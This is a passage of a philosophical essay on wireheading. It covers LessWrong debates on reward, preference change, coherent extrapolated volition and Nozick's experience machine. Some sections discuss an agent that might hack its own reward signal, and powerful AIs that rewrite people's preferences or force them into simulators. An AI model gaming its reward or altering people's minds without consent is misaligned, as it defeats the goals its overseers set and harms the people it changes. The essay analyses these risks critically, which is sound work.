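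7. A wireheaded future feels as if something is missing. He regarded this as an intuition pump, a story that produces a feeling without giving a reason for it.
8. Society disapproves of wireheading. He answered, "So what?"

His answers to the last four arguments are reasonable, since none of those arguments would persuade anyone who didn't already dislike the idea. His answer to the fourth is less fair. A commenter pointed out that muflax could ask the same questions about reward: why does he care about it, and how does he know he is really getting it? Another objected that muflax treated reward as the obvious fallback once other goals proved unclear, although people who decide that nothing matters go on to do all sorts of things. A third reader copied out the opening of the post with "torture" in place of "wireheading". The parody makes a serious point, because someone who cannot see what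 "valuing" means has no reason to prefer bliss to agony either.

There is good evidence for muflax's view that people don't know their own motives, and Muehlhauser himself later helped publicize it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an experiment in which people looked at two photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One said he liked her smile, although he had picked a solemn woman. In another experiment, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the left half. He got up, and when they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

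These results should make people less sure that they care about scientific discovery and not just the thrill of it. But the results cast equal doubt on muflax's report that he only ever seeks rewarding feelings, because that report also relies on introspection.

### An agent that wants paperclips

The most instructive reply to muflax described a paperclip maximizer, a machine that uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then takes the action with the highest number. One possible action is to edit the model so that the predicted number becomes astronomically large. A commenter asked whether the machine would do this. It would not, because its current model correctly predicts that editing the model creates no paperclips. The machine uses its predictions to choose actions, but it is trying to increase the number of paperclips, not the predicted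 number.

muflax answered that this depends on how somebody builds the machine. One that worked like a thermostat, responding only to an internal signal, would notice that a huge number produces a huge signal, and would wirehead itself at once. He thought humans were more likely to be like this, as the other design is more complicated. Technical writers draw the same distinction. Muehlhauser and Helm contrast a machine that only maximizes expected reward, and so may wirehead itself, with one that assigns value to states of the world. Tomasik (2014), an essay on how organisms fake their reward signals, adds that some agents might never wirehead because they are too dumb to know how, and others because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals.

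The paperclip maximizer shows that an agent can care about something outside its own head, but not that people do. muflax doubted that they do because human minds learn by reinforcement, and he thought any such mind should wirehead if it could. When people say they don't want to, he preferred to explain this by mechanisms already known to exist, such as mistaken introspection or a wish to make a good impression. His critic replied that what people say about their desires must be at least weak evidence of what they want.

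muflax's inference from reinforcement to wireheading is the weakest part of his case. If a girl's teacher gives her a sticker for every book she finishes, she may still be reading at forty, long after she has stopped caring about stickers. The stickers explain how she came to love books, but they aren't what she looks for in one. In the same way, reward may train a brain to care about friends or discoveries without making reward the thing it cares about, just as natural selection produced people who use contraception.

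Suppose a gardener gets 8 units of reward from seeing her roses bloom, and a wire would give her 100. If she chooses whichever future gives her the most reward, she takes the wire. If she judges each future by what she cares about now, and she cares about roses, she refuses because her roses would die in the wired future. Until somebody offers her a wire, she waters her roses under either rule. We can therefore learn little from ordinary behaviour about which kind of agent people are, which is why both sides kept returning to imaginary machines.

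### Liking the thought of it

In a few real-life cases, people act knowing they will never feel the benefit. ArisKatsaris, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, pointed to atheists who are about to die and leave their property to their children or to charity. If they cared only about pleasure, they would spend it all on prostitutes and drugs.

His opponent answered that the thought of leaving a legacy is itself pleasant. Another commenter generalized this, arguing that wanting something is always just liking the thought of it. He applied this to someone who can save humanity only by taking a drug that makes her forget what she has done, causes two minutes of horrible suffering and then kills her. He said she takes it because the thought of saving humanity pleases her more than the alternative.

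A reader replied that this confuses how a mind chooses with what it chooses. Engineers could build a paperclip maximizer that felt pleasure when it considered making paperclips and took whichever action felt most pleasant to consider, but its goal would still be to make paperclips. If it instead pictured each option as a colour and chose the brightest, nobody would say its goal was brightness.

This answer is convincing, and it makes the theory count against wireheading. If people always do what they most like the thought of, then someone who is revolted by the thought of the electrode does not want it, however much pleasure it would bring her. The claim that people seek the most *future* pleasure would give her a reason to accept it, but the woman who takes the fatal drug is a counterexample.

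### Acting against one's own judgement

muflax had said that he could not remember enjoying something while wanting to stop. A commenter told him that this was happening at that moment. He was enjoying writing his reply, wished he had the motivation to cook lunch instead, and knew he would regret it when he was hungry an hour later. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgement about what is best.

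muflax said that he had akrasia too, but he put it down to being mistaken about what he liked and to conflicts between parts of his brain. As soon as he noticed that he wasn't enjoying something, he either stopped or found that he was doing it to avoid guilt or embarrassment. Some economists go further and say that people always want whatever they actually do, and claim otherwise to look good. The commenter asked why, in that case, people fight their akrasia in private, where there is nobody to impress, and why they remember being happier when they won. muflax admitted that this was a good point and that he could no longer make sense of it either way.

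He conceded more than he needed to, because someone who wants only reward can still act against his own plans if he gives too much weight to rewards that come soon. Psychologists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus the delay, measured here in hours. Suppose writing a comment gives the man 10 points at once, and cooking lunch gives him 15 points an hour after he starts. At breakfast, five hours before noon, the comment is worth 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7 to him and lunch 15 ÷ 7 = 2.1, so he plans to cook. At noon the comment is worth 10 and lunch only 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so he writes the comment. Even though he wants only reward, he can predict at breakfast that he will do this, and he can regret it by one o'clock.

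Akrasia therefore shows that people do not have one stable ranking of their options, but not that they care about anything besides reward. For that, the man would have to think it better to do something that brings him less reward even in the long run, as the dying atheist apparently does.

### Who is in charge?

The same commenter offered muflax a more speculative explanation of why people refuse. He suggested that at least two processes in the brain compete to make decisions. One goes for safe, immediate rewards, while the other plans ahead and pursues goals in the outside world. The first can overpower the second, as happens with drugs or under stress, so the second tries to avoid situations where it might lose control. Wireheading would put the reward-seeking process permanently in charge. He guessed that the planning process would give up any amount of pleasure to keep some control.

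This would also explain why the wording matters so much. Few computer games ruin anyone's life, so when someone describes wireheading as a wonderful game, the planning process sees no threat. When someone compares it to heroin, it does. (He added that the planning process is easy to fool, since most addicts insist that they could stop.)

muflax asked why anyone should side with the planning process. The commenter answered, "I am not siding with it, I am it." This is a striking reply, but it may only describe which part of a person writes comments on the internet. If the reward-seeking process can't argue, it will lose every argument, whatever its claims deserve.

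When muflax first heard of wireheading, he thought of liberation from suffering, and he had never seen it as a question of control. He compared it to deep meditation and vivid dreams he had enjoyed. He worried that he might settle for something awesome and miss something better. He also liked a remark by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who says that when she opens a menu she wonders with interest what she will choose. He accepted that the difference over control helped explain the disagreement, but he was not sure it helped him decide about wireheading.

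The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, part of the dispute is between people who identify with different parts of their own minds. Since muflax doesn't fear losing control, that fear gives him no reason to refuse wireheading, and other people have no reason to accept it just because he is indifferent.

### Should an AI serve what people want, like or approve of?

An AI that set out to help people would have to know which of these parts to listen to. Under *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a commenter distinguished four attitudes by whether they are quick and automatic or slow and deliberate, and by whether they concern doing something or judging what happens:

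| | Doing something | Judging what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and automatic | Wanting | Liking |
| Slow and deliberate | Planning | Approving |

Imagine a retired bookkeeper who feels a strong pull towards slot machines, though she hates every minute she spends at them. She loves singing in a choir but often can't be bothered to leave the house for it. On Sundays she visits her brother in a nursing home. She neither looks forward to these visits nor enjoys them, but she considers them the best thing she does all week. An AI that served her wants would take her to the casino. One that served her likings would take her to choir practice, until it learned to stimulate her brain directly. One that served what she approves of would take her to the nursing home.

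Wants are hard to measure. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, a post from July 2011, Scott Alexander suggested that wanting is how the motivation to act feels from the inside, and liking is how reinforcement feels. He warned that researchers instead treat them as two separately evolved systems. On his account, the brain learns a reward together with its setting, so people crave popcorn at the cinema but not at a used car dealership. Occasional rewards are especially good at keeping people going, which is why a bad golfer may play every week despite spending most of each game angry with himself. A few seconds of effort can stop someone from fetching a book he would much rather be reading. Alexander concluded that talk of "preferences" oversimplifies all this. One reader replied that only one future can happen, so people still have to form some idea of what it should be, even if they can't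 find one ready-made in their psychology.

Muehlhauser and Helm asked what an extremely powerful AI would do if programmers gave it each of the simple goals. To maximize pleasure as neuroscientists understand it, the AI might alter people's brains so that they got the greatest possible pleasure from one easily provided experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. They thought maximizing the satisfaction of desires could have a similar result. People's desires contradict each other, and one person often gets what she wants only if somebody else doesn't. An AI could avoid both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

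The philosopher Alexandra Zinke notes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts, and she argues that the second sometimes seems morally right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kaufman's 2012 post wrote that preference utilitarianism only changes the kind of wireheading, since the AI would now make people want whatever is already the case. When someone replied that most people would strongly object, he answered that they would object only until the AI had changed them.

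Combining happiness and preference satisfaction into one goal doesn't help. In the same thread, a commenter gave the example of an agent that maximizes the logarithm of happiness plus the logarithm of satisfied preferences, which penalizes a very low score on either. If a good ordinary life gets 20 for each, it scores about 6.0. Someone an AI has forcibly wireheaded might get 100 for happiness but only 1 for preferences, for a score of about 4.6. But if the AI also rewrites her preferences so that she gets 100 for both, her score rises to 9.2.

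To block this, another commenter borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Somebody offers to get you addicted to a drug whose only effect is to make you want more of it, and promises you a lifetime's supply. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet your life would be no better. Parfit attributed this to people's global preferences, which concern what sort of life to lead and what desires to have. An AI could of course change those too. The commenter answered that creating a being with such preferences in this way is always wrong. That may be true, but then satisfying preferences is not the only thing that matters.

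Global preferences are close to what the commenter's table calls approving. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured building on them. Their examples include Mary, who wants cake and wishes she didn't, and Ryan, who lost his desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. They therefore recommended something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would take account of the desires people wish they had. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), the essayist Brian Tomasik also leans towards idealized preferences, though he has strong intuitions on both sides and is somewhat drawn to giving the brain's pleasure and pain systems extra weight.

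Approval is the best of the three guides, because people can use it to criticize their own cravings and pleasures, and because most people would disapprove of an AI that tampered with what they approve of. It doesn't rule out wireheading, since someone with muflax's outlook might approve of it on reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm also admitted that nobody knew which method of idealizing values to use, whose values to include or how far those values would converge.

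They did suggest starting with the part of the brain that plans. Some research indicates that the brain has one system that plans by modelling the world and an older one that repeats whatever worked before. They hoped that the planning system might contain a consistent set of values, which the older system obscures by interfering with people's choices. An AI that took its values from the planning system alone would give weight to the bookkeeper's Sundays but not to the slot machines. Designing it that way would assume, without asking anyone, that muflax's critic was right about which part of the mind is the person.

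## If you would want it afterwards, are you wrong to refuse it now?

In the comments on *Welcome to Heaven*, Wei Dai suggested that people who refuse wireheading may be wrong about what they prefer, since they have never felt such bliss. A friendly AI might work out that they would choose wireheading if they knew how it felt, and tell them so.

A weaker argument is that a wirehead would be glad to be one, so anyone who refuses must be mistaken about what she wants. Sotala had often heard this argument and had used it himself. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, he at first attributed it to Wei Dai, then added a correction at Wei Dai's request. Wei Dai had relied on the judgement of the person as she is now, with one more piece of knowledge, whereas the weaker argument relies on her judgement after the wire has altered her brain.

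### Anti-wireheading

Sotala's post answers the weaker argument well. Wanting and liking are separate processes, so engineers could create a wirehead who wanted nothing but the bliss, one who didn't care whether it continued, or one who enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. A wirehead's approval therefore depends on how they wired her, and it can't show that she was wrong to refuse.

Sotala then imagined "anti-wireheading", in which engineers rewire a man so that he is in excruciating pain and compulsively seeks it out again if it ever stops. He would have refused the operation beforehand, and now he would resist anyone who tried to reverse it. Hardly anyone would say he has discovered that he was wrong about agony. The operation changed his preference rather than revealing one he already had. Sotala thought the same was true of an operation that made people want bliss.

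A person's approval of wireheading after the operation is poor evidence that it is good for them. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that sushi suits her taste. If it does, there is a 90% chance that she will want more after her first meal, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. If she does want more, the chance that it suits her rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 30% chance that a wirehead's life would be good for her. The operation guarantees that she will approve of that life whether it is good or not, so her estimate should stay at 30% when she does.

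A hedonist can accept this. She opposes anti-wireheading because it hurts and favours wireheading because it feels good, so Sotala's example only stops her from also citing the wirehead's approval as support.

Philosophers have a similar worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say that she doesn't want to learn to read. Her contentment is weak evidence that she is better off illiterate, because she might have adjusted to almost anything. The man who seeks agony is an extreme case. A wirehead differs importantly from both, since she has real pleasure as well as an adjusted preference.

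People often rely on their future approval, and often sensibly. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes working on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. But a fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and be glad she had it, and this doesn't seem a good reason to conceive at fourteen. Parents who leave a baby's deafness uncured will love the deaf adult he becomes and be glad they didn't cure him, but parents who cure it will be glad too. The same reasoning would support both choices, so it must go wrong at least sometimes. It would also support both choices about wireheading, because a woman who refuses and keeps her work and friends will probably be glad she did.

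Harman considers a principle that might seem to justify this kind of reasoning: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in no worse a position to know or evaluate the facts, you should have that preference now. A hedonist would say that the wirehead is in a better position because she knows what bliss is like. An opponent would say that the wirehead is in a worse one because she can no longer feel why anyone would care about what she gave up. Until they agree on this, the principle cannot settle whether refusing is wrong.

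### Sushi, beef and ice cream

Sotala also drew a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can be wrong about what they want. One reader was surprised to find so little scepticism about this on Less Wrong. Another pointed out that someone who wants a thing on Monday but not on Friday may have been right about her desires on both days, but that this doesn't make anybody's beliefs about their own desires infallible. Sotala agreed that people can be mistaken in the everyday sense, and said he had meant something narrower.

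Commenters used examples about food to look for the difference. In one, a friend bribes or forces someone to try sushi against her wishes, and she likes it so much that she eats it all the time. The sequence of events looks the same if the friend gives her a wire instead. It is natural to say that she was wrong about the sushi, but the commenter who made the comparison did not think she was wrong about the wire.

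A second commenter explained this by what she had predicted. She expected to dislike sushi and was wrong. Someone who refuses the wire usually expects, correctly, to enjoy it immensely, so the pleasure gives them no reason to reconsider unless it is even greater than they imagined.

The commenter who had introduced the sushi also described an ardent vegetarian. Someone forces him to eat beef, and he likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it causes him tremendous distress. He was right not to want beef, because he objected to more than the taste. His distress shows that he still has the same values and has only acquired a craving that overpowers them. If he had lost all concern for animals after his first steak, he would feel no distress, but this wouldn't show that he had been wrong to care about them. A wire could likewise either overpower someone's values or remove them.

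Wei Dai replied with an example in which changing one's mind is plainly right. You are choosing between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream and prefer the red one only because you like red. An AI tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Sotala said he would switch. He would also change his mind about a house if he learned that people underestimate how much long commutes affect their happiness and overestimate the effect of extra space. In both cases he would learn how to get something he already wanted. But he would not switch if he wanted the best ice cream he could have *as long as it wasn't blue*. Someone can similarly want the best possible life as long as the enjoyment doesn't come from a wire.

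Wei Dai answered that people may know bliss would be the best feeling without knowing how good the best is. Sotala doubted this knowledge would sway many people but accepted that it might sway some. Suppose a woman values everything she would give up at 100 points and guesses that the bliss is worth 60. If it is worth 500 by her own standards, refusing it is the same kind of mistake as choosing the red ice cream. Yudkowsky said he would refuse however good it felt, so he would not be making this mistake. Wei Dai's argument seriously challenges only people who would accept the wire at some level of pleasure.

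### Eight ways a preference can change

Wei Dai drew up a list to separate the legitimate changes from the others, taking most of it from a comment by someone called Andreas. Of the examples in this table, only the ice cream is his.

| What changes the preference | Wei Dai's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | A mother who wants to treat her children equally works out that her will favours the eldest |
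| New evidence | Acceptable | Learning how the blue ice cream tastes |
| Correcting an earlier error in reasoning | Acceptable | A man stops avoiding trains when he finds a slip in his estimate of the danger |
| Forgetting information | It depends | Taking a pill to forget that one lives in a simulation |
| Making a new error in reasoning | Unacceptable | A gambler decides that red is due to come up |
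| Unintentional physical change | Unacceptable | A brain injury ends a man's desire for his wife |
| Intentional physical change | It depends | A woman edits her brain to enjoy exercise |
| Anything else | It depends | |

Wei Dai treated his own argument as a case of new evidence, because someone who knew what anti-wireheading felt like would obviously refuse it. The AI could get a different answer only by asking what the man would want after the operation, and Wei Dai compared that change to brain damage. Tasting sushi also counts as new evidence. The vegetarian learns how beef tastes, but his irresistible craving for it isn't evidence of anything he cares about.

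The list is less clear about deliberate changes, because it does not specify whose intention matters. The engineers deliberately rewired the man to seek agony, but he never wanted them to. If he had asked them to do it, Wei Dai's answer would presumably depend on why.

Sotala doubted that even otherwise acceptable changes, such as updating a person's mind on new evidence or correcting her errors, should be made if she doesn't want them. For instance, many people whose parents died of an inherited disease choose not to find out whether they carry the gene.

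### Is knowing how bliss feels information or alteration?

The philosopher L. A. Paul published a book in 2014 about experiences that nobody can fully understand in advance. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, being told that durian fruit "smells like dead rats" does not teach you what it is like to taste it or how you would value the taste. You have to try it. Other experiences change people's core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves its title phrase for experiences that both teach you something you could not otherwise learn and change your core preferences, such as having a child, Paul's main example. If supreme bliss is like durian, sampling it could be new evidence of the kind Wei Dai had in mind. If it is more like becoming a parent, the AI may be unable to supply the knowledge without also changing the person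 who judges it.

Sotala's answer to Wei Dai depended on this difficulty. Remembering happiness does not make people happy again. Depending on what they associate with the memory, they may feel a little of the happiness, long for it, feel bitter at having lost it, or feel nothing. Sotala thought that if an AI gave a simulated person a memory of bliss without any emotional associations, her preferences would stay the same. She would only have stored in another form what she already knew, that the wire feels a thousand times better than anything else.

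But a memory with all the emotion removed may leave out what Wei Dai wanted her to learn. Someone who remembered the taste of durian but not whether she enjoyed it would not know how she values it. Restoring the emotion is risky too, because stimulation can leave people craving more even when they do not judge it worth having. A simulated person who asks for the wire may therefore be expressing a craving rather than a discovery that the experience is worth having.

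A fairer test would let a woman feel the bliss and remember how good it was, but prevent the craving. She would then return to her friends and work for a year before anyone asked what she wanted. Even some people who reject permanent wireheading might not object to this trial. One commenter on *Why No Wireheading?* regarded permanent wireheading as death but thought a reversible version would be only pleasurable suspended animation. If she chose the wire after that year, it would be hard to argue that she was merely addicted. But someone would have to decide which traces of the experience count as memory and which as craving, and the brain may not separate the two cleanly.

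Some philosophers think Paul exaggerated how little people can know in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Everybody has felt some pleasure, so people could try to imagine bliss in the same way. According to the entry, these replies are weakest for extreme changes such as gaining a new sense. A feeling a thousand times better than any other might be as hard to imagine as a new sense.

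Testimony from wireheads would help only if their experience applied to you. The philosopher Sarah Moss considers a woman who hears that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous. If only 10% of mothers who declined an epidural found it miraculous, and she intends to decline one, she can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of doing so. For the same reason, a contented person can learn little about the wire from Heath's patients.

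### Which changes may an AI extrapolate?

An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition could predict what people would want after any change to their brains, not only after learning more. Sotala pointed out that the AI's designers therefore need a reason to include some changes and exclude others. One commenter replied that if Sotala was right, the proposal was very bad, because it would produce a future that nobody wants. That goes too far, because in the ice cream example, a person who acts on the AI's advice about the flavour gets more of what she already wanted.

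Another commenter suggested including only the changes that people would welcome now. The AI would work out what someone would want after such a change, including any further changes they would then welcome, and repeat this until they wanted no more. The commenter noted that the order of the changes probably affects what kind of person the process ends with. Suppose a nurse would welcome becoming more patient and also more ambitious. If she becomes patient first, she is content on her ward and no longer wants to be more ambitious. If she becomes ambitious first, she trains as a surgeon and no longer cares about patience.

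The same problem applies to learning. A commenter who distrusted extrapolation wrote that people's values depend on the order in which they learn things and the feelings they come to associate with them. Someone who learns how bliss feels before she learns about addiction may view the wire differently from someone who learns about addiction first. He thought that if the AI tried to allow for every order, the possible people would agree on hardly anything.

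Another reader did not mind this, because he wanted the AI to find a "nice and tolerable" future, not a perfect one. His answer is less reassuring for wireheading, because some of the possible people might regard a universe of wireheads as heaven and others as a catastrophe. But under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should act only to the extent that people's improved wishes agree, so it would have no mandate to wirehead a woman if half of her possible selves chose the wire and half refused.

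### One small improvement at a time

A commenter who wanted the AI to "fix" people who refuse the wire argued that such people would accept it in stages. He wrote that wireheading is not sharply distinct from other improvements to the mind. Most people would welcome the smallest improvements, and each would make the next seem desirable. Eventually a person would be just short of wireheading and would see clearly that it was the way to be. He concluded that refusing at the outset comes from a mistaken idea of what wireheading is and what matters.

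Suppose a translator spends ten evenings a month with her friends. Each improvement makes her happier but takes away one of those evenings, which by then she values only slightly. After ten improvements she is blissful and alone. She was glad to take each step, but at the start she would have been appalled by the last one. These judgements don't contradict each other, because her values changed between them. The series shows that she can come to want the wire, not that she wanted it all along. A similar series could lead to the man who seeks agony, if each step made a little more pain attractive.

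People might also get stuck without meaning to. A commenter imagined Jane Doe, who wants to want to exercise and edits her preferences so that she does. She gets the calibration slightly wrong and stays on her treadmill day and night, without enjoying it or ever wanting to get off. Another reader hoped that people would get bored and leave such loops, as he had after less than a week of playing *Gran Turismo* constantly. This would help only if they had not edited out their boredom.

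Eleven days before Sotala's post, commenters on Wei Dai (2010), *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, had discussed the danger of a gradual slide. One commenter described a friend, a former heroin addict, who had known that he was failing out of school and wasting away, but had not cared as long as there was more heroin. He quit only after he ran out of money, nearly died and spent time in an institution, with help from his mother and a drug that blocks opioids. The commenter feared that once people could alter their preferences freely, they would all slide into wireheading because it was easy.

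Someone answered that people who could edit their preferences would probably move them away from wireheading, since bookshops sell far more advice on losing weight and saving money than on being content to be fat or poor. This is a reasonable ground for hope, because a tool that can strengthen a craving can also remove it. But the tool protects people only while they still want to resist, and a gradual slide towards wireheading changes what they want.

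Gradual change is not bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who get coffee, then have dinner, and decades later look back at a relationship that has reshaped their plans and preferences in ways neither could have imagined. Nobody thinks the relationship is a mistake just because their younger selves might have rejected it. But people in love respond to what they learn about each other and can stop if they learn something bad, whereas the translator's improvements make her approve of the next step whatever she learns.

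### Consent beforehand

rwallace applied his demand for informed consent to anyone who might propose to rewire his brain, whether a neighbour, a doctor, the government or a genie. The rule forbids denisbider's plan to rewrite objectors' preferences, and it protects wireheads too. If Wei Dai chose the wire, rwallace might think he was missing a great deal, but he would have no right to disconnect him by force.

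Sotala had already warned that consent has pitfalls, and the man who seeks agony shows the worst one. He will never agree to a cure, so a strict rule requiring consent leaves him in pain for good. One could reply that the engineers had no right to alter him and that a cure merely undoes the wrong. This reply works if he never agreed to the alteration, but not if he asked for it.

Another reader asked about people whose mental disabilities are too severe for them to consent to anything. rwallace would repair the disability first, if the technology existed, and then ask for consent. This is sensible when someone can't understand the question, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a disability. The commenter who called the refusal of wireheading neurotic would presumably treat the refusal itself as a disability and repair it before asking for consent.

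The rule also has to specify how much a person must know to give consent. If an AI expects the translator's improvements to end in solitary bliss and describes only the next one, her consent is hardly informed. She should hear about the likely outcome before she starts, while she can still judge it by her original values. But the rule can't require her to know how that outcome will feel, because then nobody could consent to having a first child.

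### Can new desires make up for lost ones?

Philosophers have discussed the same problem using examples other than wireheading. In 2006 Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace his love of his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking with a taste for casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires would be easier to satisfy, so he would get more satisfaction over his lifetime. If a person's good consists of satisfaction alone, he should take the pill. John Rawls had objected in 1982 that such theories treat people as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment for a more satisfying life.

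Some philosophers avoid this result by counting only the preferences a person has anyway, so that creating a new preference in order to satisfy it is neither good nor bad. On this view, Arneson loses his marriage, and his delight in television does not make up for it. Sushi is different because the woman was already disposed to like it, so the meal satisfied a taste she had without knowing it. But people are also disposed to like bliss, so a person who refuses the wire is giving up something that matters by her own standards, even if other things matter to her more.

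It is hard to say which preferences a person has independently of the choice she faces. If only present wishes count, an adviser should ignore the fact that a careless twenty-year-old will want a pension at seventy. If he counts the wishes she will have without interference, he has no reason to stop her from swallowing Arneson's pill by accident, since she will be delighted with it afterwards. A better rule counts the wishes she will have whichever option she takes. She will want the pension in any case, but she will want the television only if she swallows the pill. A drawback of this rule is that it also excludes the love a parent will feel only if she has the child.

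The choice of date matters even more for an AI acting on everyone's behalf. Wei Dai's post on time inconsistency starts from the worry that an AI might change people's preferences instead of the world, which DanielLC had raised on a utilitarian forum in 2007. Wei Dai considered an AI that adds up the utilities of everyone who ever exists in a possible future. Such an AI might kill everybody alive and create people who are easier to please. An AI that counts only the people who exist when it makes a decision has no reason to do this, but its goal changes whenever someone is born or dies. If it can rewrite itself, it would foresee these changes and permanently fix its goal on the people alive when it does so.

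Wei Dai doubted that a utilitarian should let the people alive at one arbitrary time shape the whole future. A commenter answered that many of those people care about future generations and would want the AI to consider them. Another commenter thought that tying the AI's goal to unaltered humans living today would leave no room for growth. People alive now could ask the AI to let their descendants develop their own values, but they would then have to decide whether those descendants may become wireheads.

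## What do refusals of the experience machine show?

Yudkowsky's refusal of Stock's pill had a famous precedent. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* whether they would plug into his experience machine. Scientists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences two years at a time, and once inside you would not know that they were artificial. Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would maintain the machines and their duties to other people, who could plug in too.

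Nozick thought people would refuse for three reasons. They want to do things, not only to feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world designed by people. He also imagined a "transformation machine", which turns you into the sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever you would have achieved. He found these disturbing as well, because machines would be living people's lives for them.

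Philosophers usually reconstruct his argument in roughly this form:

1. If only experience affected how well a person's life goes, life in the machine would be better than an ordinary life.
2. Most people would refuse to enter, even after setting aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why so many people value it is that it really is valuable.
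5. Therefore, more than experience affects how well a life goes.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument from people's refusals to enter the machine works better as an inference to the best explanation than as a strict proof, since people can value things that have no value. A better explanation of the refusals would therefore weaken the argument. If the argument succeeds, it refutes hedonism and every other theory on which how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside.

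For decades philosophers treated Nozick's experience machine as decisive. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would or leaned towards it. Richard Carrier complained that the survey asked only whether respondents would enter, not why, although Nozick wanted to know their reasons.

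### A simulator that hardly anyone buys

Psychohistorian's LessWrong post *A Much Better Life?*, published nine days after *Welcome to Heaven*, is a fictional memo to the head of the Omega Corporation from Gamma, its vice president for hedonic maximization. The company sells a Much-Better-Life Simulator, which gives customers the most enjoyable life they could have and erases their memory of entering it. Sales are far below forecast. Gamma's researchers told people that once they tried the simulator they would never want their old lives back, and several gave this as their reason for refusing a free trial.

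Gamma is baffled by customers who say they want to accomplish something, since inside a simulator they would feel that they had accomplished far more. An early version had an off switch, which focus groups liked, but the company removed it because it thought no reasonable agent would want to interrupt a perfect life. Gamma now proposes to force everyone who can afford a simulator into one and bill them for it, though it worries that it is "just not getting" something.

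Gamma makes the mistake that Sotala had just described, treating a customer's later satisfaction as an argument for entering. Users don't remember going in, so they would stay even if entering had been a mistake. Someone who cares about her work or her brother outside has good reason to avoid a trial that would make her forget the choice. The off switch also matters for this reason, because a person who would accept a month in the simulator but not a lifetime objects to its permanence and may have nothing against artificial experience.

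A reader asked why Gamma and Omega had not entered simulators themselves. If they were staying outside for the greater good, they should have understood why their customers might do the same. The author admitted that this looked like a plot hole but thought it fitted the story's purpose.

Like Nozick, Psychohistorian assumed that most people would refuse the machine. Another reader thought that people's answers about imaginary machines were only signalling, and that we should wait to see what they do with real ones. Someone else pointed out that video games had become a bigger industry than films despite strong social disapproval. Playing games for an evening is very different from spending a lifetime in a tank, but these readers were right that the argument needed evidence.

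### People who are told they are already inside

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published some that same year. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a man named Mr. Smith rings their doorbell. He apologizes and tells them that someone connected their brain to an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program has produced their whole life so far. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real life.

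De Brigard varied what he told participants about that real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing about it chose reality, compared with 50% of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. In another version, Smith added only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 41% chose reality.

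De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. It may arise because people tend to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, avoid choices they might regret, or want to justify what they have already invested. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested in 2006 testing for the bias by proposing a change in the opposite direction and seeing whether people oppose that too. De Brigard applied much the same test to Nozick's machine.

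One commenter on *A Much Better Life?* wrote that blind people who could remember seeing, including the commenter, would eagerly accept a treatment that restored their sight, but people blind from birth had more mixed feelings about it. When Pearce mentioned De Brigard's experiment on LessWrong in 2012, Anja replied that people may want to stay in touch with their own past more than with reality.

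Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The prison result is also hard to interpret, because someone who values reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to years in a cell. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) suggests that many people hold a view of this kind, on which reality has value but a large enough difference in pleasure outweighs it.

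Buscicchi (2021) gives a good reply in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, citing a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Only 26% of people accepted a machine that would save them from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences, compared with 29% for an ordinary experience machine. If misery were enough to keep 87% of De Brigard's students in the machine, it should have led more of Hindriks and Douven's participants to enter one. But the prisoner in De Brigard's scenario also loses freedom and company, which people may value apart from pleasure, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

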